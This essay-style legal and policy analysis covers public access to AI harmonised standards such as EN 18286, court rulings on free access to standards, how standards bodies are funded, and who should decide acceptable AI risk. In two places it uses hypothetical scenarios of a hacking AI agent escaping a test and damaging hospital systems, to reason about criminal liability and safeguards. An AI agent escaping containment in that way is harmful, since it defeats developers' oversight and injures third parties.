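The European Ombudsman's inquiry concerned how openly committees write the AI standards, but most people must also pay to read the finished standards. The standards bodies claim copyright and sell copies through their national members. The German member, DIN (2026), advertised its September 2026 edition of EN 18286, the quality management standard for the AI Act, from €149.80. When the Commission gave the standard legal force in October, it published the title and number in the Official Journal but not the text.

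For a large developer, €150 is a trivial expense. But if Parliament gave such a standard weight in a failure-to-prevent trial, and the developer was acquitted after an AI agent damaged someone's systems, the victim might have to buy the standard to understand why. If the AI Act's other standards cost about the same, a set covering all ten areas the Commission asked for would cost about €1,500.

The Greek standards body's website displays CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft for free, but readers need the final text to check what the committee changed after that.

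### The duty to publish the law, and who can complain

People can obey the law only if they can find out what it is. The senior judge Tom Bingham made accessibility the first of his principles in *The Rule of Law* (2010), and the European Court of Human Rights requires criminal law to be accessible and foreseeable.

The usual reply is correct that a voluntary standard binds nobody. A company can ignore EN 18286 and show in some other way that it meets the AI Act, and in that sense the standard is closer to an engineering textbook than to a statute. But Johansen's *When the technical meets the political* points out that a manufacturer that does not follow a harmonised standard has to prove compliance by other means, which are often costly, or withdraw the product.

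A developer would also struggle to argue that a price of €150 made the law inaccessible. In *Groppera Radio v Switzerland* (1990), a radio company complained that Switzerland had not published in full the international telecommunications rules it was applying. The European Court of Human Rights rejected the complaint because the rules were technical and meant for specialists, who knew how to obtain them. The court expected a broadcasting business to inform itself, with advisers if necessary.

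People who don't have to follow the standard, such as victims, journalists, researchers and members of Parliament, have a better complaint than developers do if they can't read it. They may want to know whether a developer followed the standard and whether it was any good.

### How European courts opened the standards

The European case law began with *James Elliott Construction* (2016), in which a builder sued its supplier, Irish Asphalt, over the crushed stone beneath a youth centre in Dublin. Pyrite in the stone had made the floors heave and crack. The Irish Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the harmonised standard for such stone. The Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard, even though a private body had written it, because the standard had legal effects and was therefore part of EU law.

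However, the Court of Justice also held that the presumption attached to the standard did not bind the Irish court when it decided whether the stone met the quality the contract required. The presumption was about access to the European market. Similarly, a presumption under the AI Act would not apply in an English criminal trial unless Parliament legislated for it.

The judges had not been asked whether the public could read harmonised standards free of charge. Two non-profit organisations, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, raised that question in 2018. *Is it really all about the money*, a scholarly article on the case, explains that they asked the European Commission for four standards it had cited under EU rules on toy safety and chemicals. The Commission refused, to protect the standards body's commercial interests. The organisations challenged the refusal, relying on *James Elliott*,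 but lost at the General Court in 2021.

They won on appeal. The court ruled that the standards were part of EU law because of their legal effects, so there was an overriding public interest in disclosing them (Court of Justice of the European Union, *The European harmonised technical standards on the safety of toys*, 2024). The ruling largely defeated the argument that a voluntary standard is not law, at least for standards that carry a presumption of conformity.

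The Court did not say that the standards had lost their copyright. Its adviser, the Advocate General, had proposed excluding harmonised standards from copyright altogether. In *Copyright protection of harmonized standards not in question* (2024), Danish Standards welcomed the Court's decision not to follow that proposal. The standards bodies also maintain that copyright still limits what people may do with a document the Commission releases, which would mean that a campaigner could read EN 18286 but not post it online.

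A dispute over cigarettes extended the principle to international standards. An EU directive limits the tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide in cigarette smoke and requires laboratories to measure them using methods in standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A Dutch foundation that campaigns against youth smoking thought that filter cigarettes on sale exceeded the limits. In 2022 the Court of Justice held that the unpublished standards could bind companies with access to the official version but not the public generally, according to a summary in Debrecen Sun's *Filter cigarettes*.

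When the case returned, the Court of Justice of the European Union went further. On 21 April 2026 it confirmed that the foundation must be able to check the cigarettes against the prescribed methods, even though everyone involved had obtained the standards. According to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-155/24, Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), access has to be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The foundation was an outsider checking on an industry, much as a victim or a journalist would be after an AI incident.

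### The American cases

American courts have approached the problem through copyright law. Georgia's official code combined the state's statutes with annotations, such as summaries of court decisions. A private publisher drafted the annotations for a state commission and sold the printed set for $412. Public.Resource.Org posted the whole code online, and Georgia sued.

In *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org* (2020), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that Georgia could not copyright the annotations in its official code. Legislators cannot hold copyright in what they write as legislators, even if it lacks the force of law, and the commission that produced the annotations was in effect part of the legislature. Chief Justice Roberts worried that "economy-class" readers would see a statute but not the annotation explaining that a court had struck it down. The rule depends on who the author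 is, so it does not cover a standard that a private body writes and a government later adopts.

In *American Society for Testing and Materials v. Public.Resource.Org* (2023), which did concern such standards, three standards bodies sued the same organisation for posting hundreds of their texts, many of which governments had incorporated into law by reference. The federal appeals court in Washington held that posting the incorporated standards for non-commercial use was fair use, an exception to copyright. It did not decide whether the standards bodies had lost their copyright, and it did not require them to publish anything themselves.

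An American court might therefore let a non-profit organisation post an AI standard incorporated into a statute, but someone would first have to obtain a copy and risk a lawsuit. The European rulings make the public authority responsible for providing access, which is safer for the reader.

### What has happened since

The two main international standards bodies, ISO and its electrical counterpart the IEC, sued the Commission on 6 December 2024. According to *Case T-631/24* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025), they argue that the Commission should have consulted them before disclosing standards, considered separately whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international ones, and assessed the effect on international relations. The cigarette ruling has probably weakened the second argument, though the directive in that case made the ISO methods compulsory,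 whereas most harmonised standards are optional.

Standards bodies read the cigarette ruling differently from campaigners. CEN and CENELEC (2026) said it confirmed the current approach and left copyright untouched.

In October 2026 the Commission proposed a new regulation on standardisation. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports that the regulation would write the court rulings into legislation and create repositories where anyone could read standards developed under EU law. It would also set clearer deadlines, which the Commission expects to help cut the average time for developing a standard from six years to four. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree to the proposal. In *For a standardisation governance act* (2024), the consumer organisation BEUC had asked for free access to harmonised standards.

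Until the repositories exist, a person who wants EN 18286 without paying can ask the Commission for it under the EU's rules on access to documents. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend that deadline. But only EU citizens, EU residents and organisations based in the EU have a right to make these requests. The Commission may answer other people but does not have to, so a British victim of an AI incident might have no enforceable claim to a standard that a British court had relied on. British courts are also free to disregard the 2024 and 2026 rulings.

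Under the Pro Codes bill, proposed in the US Congress, a standard would keep its copyright after a government incorporates it into law, provided the standards body lets the public read it online for free. In July 2024 the House of Representatives voted 248 to 127 for the bill, just short of the two-thirds it needed under a fast-track procedure. Its sponsors reintroduced it in 2025. The bill would guarantee a free official copy, which the 2023 ruling does not, but it would also strengthen the standards bodies' legal position against anyone who republished the text.

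### When a paywall becomes hard to defend in a criminal trial

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and destroys a hospital's appointment records. Prosecutors charge the developer, which tells the jury that it followed a standard, sold for €150, on isolating test environments.

If the court ignores the standard, its price leaves nobody worse off. The case for free access is also fairly weak if the court treats the standard as one factor among several. The parties would put the relevant clauses in evidence and the experts would discuss them in open court, as with a textbook. British copyright law lets people copy a work for judicial proceedings. The hospital's managers could follow most of the argument, and the jury could acquit or convict regardless of what the standard recommended.

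A rebuttable presumption is different because it means the standard can change the verdict, for example when the evidence is evenly balanced. The hospital, its insurer and any other organisation exposed to the same kind of test would want to know whether the standard dealt with the weakness the agent had used. The 2024 ruling concerned standards with this kind of effect. Free access becomes hard to refuse once a standard can change a verdict, even though the standard remains voluntary and EU law does not bind Parliament.

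The objection is overwhelming if the safe harbour is conclusive. The standard would set the boundary of the crime, and the public would have to buy the text from a private body to learn where that boundary lay. Restricted access would also make a bad standard last longer, because fewer outsiders could find its faults.

In both cases the text helps the defendant, so fair warning is not the main problem. It would become the main problem if Parliament copied the rule in British workplace safety law that treats breach of an approved code as proof of fault. A small company could then be convicted largely for departing from a document it had never bought. *Groppera* suggests that a court might still expect the company to have bought it, but Parliament would have no good reason to put anyone in that position.

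Parliament could deal with all of this in one clause that denies a standard any presumption or safe harbour until its full text is free to read. The clause should also cover superseded versions and any other standard that the standard requires a company to follow.

### Who would pay for free standards

Employers usually pay the engineers on a standards committee, but the standards bodies have to pay for meetings, editing, translation and public enquiries. Sales of standards help to cover these costs. The National Board of Trade Sweden's *Uncertainty in EU standardisation threatens product legislation* (2025) reported that the 2024 ruling had raised concerns about the standards bodies' financial sustainability. The lawyers who won that case claimed in a press release, quoted in Euronews' *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc's standards bodies funding* (2024), that the outcome would require a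 "full reset" of the European system.

Losing sales could also increase industry's influence. A standards body might replace the income by charging committee members more, and large developers could afford the fees more easily than universities or consumer groups. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), small-business groups asked that free access not be paid for with the money that helps their experts attend committees.

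Some evidence suggests that free copies harm standards bodies less than they fear. In the 2023 American case, the judges noted that Public.Resource.Org had been posting standards for 15 years, yet the standards bodies had produced no economic analysis showing harm. They also noted that one of the bodies, ASTM, had increased its sales. But these were unofficial copies, often of older editions. An official repository of current standards would probably reduce sales more.

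The sum looks manageable for AI alone. If 5,000 organisations each bought EN 18286 at about €150, the standards bodies would take in €750,000 before costs. That is less than a fifth of the €4.2 million the Commission spends each year on consumer groups and other societal groups. The 5,000 is a guess, but a government that lets the standard influence criminal verdicts could afford even several times that number. Opening every harmonised standard would cost much more, since construction alone has around 600.

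Read-only access is the cheapest option. Several American standards bodies already let people read incorporated standards on their websites, though usually without downloading or printing them. This would be enough for a victim checking one clause, but awkward for a researcher comparing several editions. Blind readers may need a copy that works with their software.

A government could instead pay the standards body to make a text free. Government departments did this by sponsoring PAS 9980, the British Standards Institution's code for assessing the fire risk of external walls on blocks of flats, which anyone can download. The same arrangement would suit an AI standard that Parliament wanted to use in criminal trials. *ISO standards that underpin EU law must be free to access* (Clarke-Williams, 2026) reports that the EU would bear the cost of opening ISO standards after the cigarette ruling.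 International bodies might refuse a price they thought too low, and IBF Solutions, a product-safety consultancy, warns that European standards could then diverge from international ones.

Public bodies can avoid the copyright dispute by drafting the standards themselves. Ofcom's codes and ministers' guidance on bribery and fraud are free online, and if the Commission wrote common specifications for AI, it would publish them in full in the Official Journal. Taxpayers would then pay for both drafting and publication, and officials would need another way to get engineers' advice.

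## Who has the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable

Free access to a standard lets people see what it requires, but it does not give its writers the right to decide how much danger other people must live with. Even when engineers agree on what a precaution achieves, somebody still has to judge how much of the remaining risk is acceptable. Engineers have no special authority to make that judgement, because most of the people at risk are outside the laboratory and never agreed to the test.

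### A choice that engineering cannot settle

Suppose a developer plans a year of tests on hacking agents. If an agent escaped, it would do £2 billion of damage to hospitals and other organisations. The chance of an escape during the year is 1 in 100, so the expected loss is £20 million. The developer can buy one of two safeguards, and all the experts agree on the figures.

| Safeguard | Cost | Remaining chance of escape | Remaining expected loss |
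|---|---|---|---|
| A | £1 million | 1 in 1,000 | £2 million |
| B | £6 million | 1 in 10,000 | £200,000 |

B costs £5 million more than A and reduces the expected loss by a further £1.8 million. Learned Hand's formula would require A but not B. The *Edwards* test would probably require B, because its extra cost is less than three times the expected loss it prevents, which is hardly grossly disproportionate. Under the FRONTIER Act's definition, the developer might need neither safeguard if the tests' expected benefits exceeded £20 million. A rule that capped the chance of escape at 1 in 5,000 would require B whatever it cost. Choosing between these legal standards means deciding how much a company must spend to protect strangers, and more data about the barriers would not help with that decision.

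Technical claims and judgements about acceptable risk are not always this easy to separate. If the evidence shows only that A leaves a chance of escape between 1 in 300 and 1 in 3,000, an engineer who reports a single figure has already decided how cautious to be. Technical drafters should therefore publish the range.

Specialists also disagree about values. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found that their disagreement about who should be responsible for AI risks was largely about values. For example, a person's view on whether infrastructure providers should answer for harm caused by interacting AI systems depends on how much weight they give to remote causes compared with direct ones.

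### How "acceptable risk" reaches the technical drafters

The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required companies to reduce the risks of high-risk systems "as far as possible" and to ensure that any remaining risk was "judged acceptable". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) examined what happened when the Commission applied similar wording to medical devices. In 2010 it objected to a standard that let manufacturers weigh the cost of a precaution, and the revised position did not allow them to consider cost. But a manufacturer can always add one more precaution, and the trade group for device certifiers reported uncertainty about where manufacturers could stop. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep cost-benefit analyses in a separate document.

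Certifiers came to accept "state of the art" measures as evidence that a manufacturer had done enough, and the phrase seems to have meant roughly current good practice in the industry. Fraser and Bello y Villarino conclude that the strict wording would shift value judgements in AI regulation to standards bodies rather than remove them, and that these bodies consist mainly of industry insiders and have little experience of human rights.

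Who decides how much risk is acceptable matters more for AI than for earlier products. *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (Gornet and Maxwell, 2024) points out that the EU had never before used harmonised standards to show compliance with fundamental rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, argues that the EU system was meant to leave only "purely technical" decisions to standards bodies, but the AI Act effectively gives them political ones.

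Fraser and Bello y Villarino want the law to state explicitly that somebody must weigh costs and benefits, and to resolve uncertainty in favour of caution. One option they suggest is essentially the *Edwards* test. They also argue that, for these judgements to have civic legitimacy, affected people should have meaningful input and a regulator with political legitimacy should make or at least guide the judgements. They quote the Commission's earlier statement that deciding what risk is acceptable for society is "an eminently political responsibility".

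The final Act requires companies to reduce risks "as far as technically feasible". The remaining risk must still be "judged to be acceptable", but the Act does not specify who should judge it. The draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, leaves that judgment to the company's own risk management system. The company that profits from the product can therefore end up making a decision that the Commission once called political.

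*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that industry should not set risk tolerances alone, partly because damage that a rich country could absorb might be catastrophic for a poorer one. It cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set such thresholds.

### Constitutional limits on giving the choice away

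In English law, Parliament decides what is a crime. The House of Lords, then the highest court, confirmed in *R v Jones* (2006) that judges can no longer create offences. Lord Bingham explained that the people's representatives in Parliament, not ministers or judges, should decide which conduct deserves criminal penalties. An offence of failing to take reasonable precautions is consistent with that principle, because Parliament creates the crime and the jury applies it. A conclusive safe harbour, under which anyone who meets a private standard cannot be convicted, is harder to defend, because the committee that writes the standard could change what the offence covers by amending a clause.

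British courts could not strike down such a law, because Parliament is sovereign and may delegate its powers. The restraint is political, since Lords committees regularly object to bills that let ministers create offences by regulation, and they would have even more reason to object if the power went to a private body. Parliament could meet part of the objection by giving legal weight only to a named edition of a standard and voting on each new one, though this would slow revision.

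EU law sets a firmer limit on delegation, which comes from *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The executive of the European Coal and Steel Community had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steelmakers to subsidise scrap metal. An Italian steelmaker challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers that a court can review against objective criteria, but not wide discretion to make policy.

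Lawyers disagree about whether harmonised standards break this rule. Two points in the standards' favour are that they are voluntary and that the European Commission reviews each one before citing it. The European Parliament and member states can also object to a cited standard, and the Commission may then keep, restrict or withdraw it. However, the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it cannot interfere with a standard's technical content if the drafters followed the procedure and the text matches the legislation. If the legislation contains no measure of acceptable risk, the Commission has little to check the drafters' judgement against. The consumer groups ANEC and BEUC want standards bodies to be given no law-making power.

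American courts are most suspicious when the power goes to private companies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and a majority of miners set hours and wages for everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which private boards proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them.

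A law that lets a private body write safety rules is easier to challenge in court if the government cannot change those rules. In 2022 a federal appeals court struck down a law that let a private authority write safety rules for horse racing, because the Federal Trade Commission could only check whether the rules were consistent with the statute. Congress responded by letting the commission rewrite them. Dean Ball's proposal for licensed private bodies could face a similar challenge, because the government would leave the content of the standards to those bodies. The risk would be smaller as long as participation was voluntary for developers.

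Neither the European nor the American doctrine would bind the UK Parliament, but both offer a sensible test for a British law, which is whether a public authority makes the final decision and can correct a private body's draft.

### Democratic control over each author

| Author | Control by elected politicians | Consultation | Control by courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts | Parliament can change the law after a verdict | None | Appeal |
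| Ministers (fraud guidance) | A minister issues it without a vote | Only the devolved authorities | Judicial review |
| Prosecutors (British DPAs) | The Attorney General supervises the Serious Fraud Office | None | A judge must approve each agreement |
| Regulator (Ofcom's codes) | Either House can reject a code | Companies, users, victims' representatives and experts | Judicial review |
| Standards bodies (EU) | The European Parliament and member states can object | Public enquiry through national bodies | The Court of Justice can interpret the standard |
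| Developers | None | None | Only if a case reaches court |
| Co-regulation (Australia's codes) | Parliament cannot strike down a registered code | The drafters must invite public comment | Courts can review the regulator's decision |

A regulator's code is subject to the strongest formal controls, but a parliamentary veto can be weaker in practice. As of 2024, the House of Commons had not rejected any secondary legislation since 1979. Members vote on the whole text, so they are unlikely to block a long code over one doubtful limit. Judicial review is also narrow, because the court considers whether the regulator acted lawfully and rationally, not whether it chose the right level of risk.

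A jury gives members of the public a direct say. English juries already make similar judgements in dangerous driving trials, where they decide whether someone drove far below the standard of a competent and careful driver. But twelve people decide one case, and another jury may set a different limit. Under a safe harbour, jurors would have no say in the limit, because whoever wrote its text would already have set it.

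### The case for leaving the decision to experts

Legislatures often delegate safety decisions, including decisions that determine guilt. In 2013 Parliament made it an offence in England and Wales to drive with more than a specified amount of certain drugs in the blood, but it left ministers to set the limits, subject to a vote in both Houses. An expert panel recommended 5 micrograms per litre for the active ingredient of cannabis and 80 for cocaine, based on the risk of a crash. Ministers set the limits at 2 and 10 because they wanted almost zero tolerance of illegal drugs. Even people who dislike that choice can see what the scientists advised and which politicians departed from it.

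Unelected specialists have also set limits on acceptable risk. In 1987, after a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station, the inspector recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable risk, and it did so the next year. It set upper limits for the annual risk of death at 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and treated a risk below about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. British regulators have used this approach for decades. The agency explained its reasoning in public, and ministers could have overruled it.

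Defenders of such arrangements can argue that a body earns authority partly through good results, a source of authority that the political scientist Fritz Scharpf called "output legitimacy". The argument is reasonable for aviation or nuclear power, where regulators have long safety records. It is weaker for AI, because no institution has a comparable record, and a few years without a disaster would not prove that a limit on the risk of rare disasters was right.

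Elected politicians may also be less careful than experts. *Great public expectations* (Parker, 2025) reports that Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI developers before the 2024 election but had not proposed a bill 18 months later. Parker works for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which campaigns for such rules. In the United States, President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of losing ground to China, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

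These are good reasons to stop a minister from quietly relaxing a limit, for example by requiring published expert advice and a vote. They are weaker reasons to take the decision away from elected politicians altogether, because voters cannot remove a standards committee that makes the same mistake.

### Whom the public trusts

The most relevant British evidence is the Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI* (2025), a survey carried out with the Alan Turing Institute. It covered more than 3,500 UK residents (UKTN, *British public demands AI laws despite government’s hands off approach, survey finds*, 2025). When asked who should be "most responsible for ensuring AI is used safely", 58% chose an independent regulator and 58% chose the companies developing AI. People aged 18 to 44 preferred the companies, while those over 55 preferred the regulator. Half said decisions about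 AI did not represent their views and values, and 27% said they did.

Support for a regulator was higher when people did not have to compare it with anyone else. In a nationally representative poll the institute published in December 2025, 89% supported an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers, according to CIR Magazine's *Public support independent AI regulation*.

University of Melbourne and KPMG's *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025) surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Respondents could agree with several statements about who should regulate AI:

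- international law: 76%
- industry, government and regulators together: 71%
- the government or existing regulators: 69%
- the industry that uses or develops AI: 65%
- a dedicated, independent AI regulator: 64%

AI companies do much worse when people have to choose whom they trust most. In October 2026, Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* asked Americans to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts got 48%, a new federal agency 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation 21% each. Fathom's *Insights Report 2025* had found a much smaller gap between experts and technology companies. In that report, 56% of Americans trusted experts to govern AI and 50% trusted technology companies, but only 35% trusted the federal government to do it well.

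Quinnipiac University's September poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that 86% of American adults would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development, and that 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) asked 2,000 American adults whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. The most common single answer was "none of the above". Among the arrangements offered, people preferred public-private and multinational partnerships. The question was about who should run AI systems, so it is only indirect evidence about who should write the rules.

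The surveys show that people want someone independent of the companies to have real power, and that many still expect the companies to take responsibility. They do not show who people want to choose between safeguards A and B, because none of the questions asked about technical advice separately from the decision about acceptable risk. Many of the answers are probably also tentative, since 83% of respondents in the 47-country survey knew of no law or policy in their country that applied to AI.

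Deliberation could produce more considered answers. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies of ordinary people are well suited to judging how much risk society should bear, since this does not normally require them to diagnose an urgent technical incident. Organisers have already tried similar methods on AI. In October 2025, 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado discussed Colorado's law on decision-making algorithms, as described in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies*. The next month, an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland produced 20 proposals, according to EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026).

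A British assembly could hear engineers explain what safeguards A and B achieve, then recommend how much more a developer should have to spend to protect other people. Its members would have no mandate to set criminal law, so Parliament would still have to vote on the limit.
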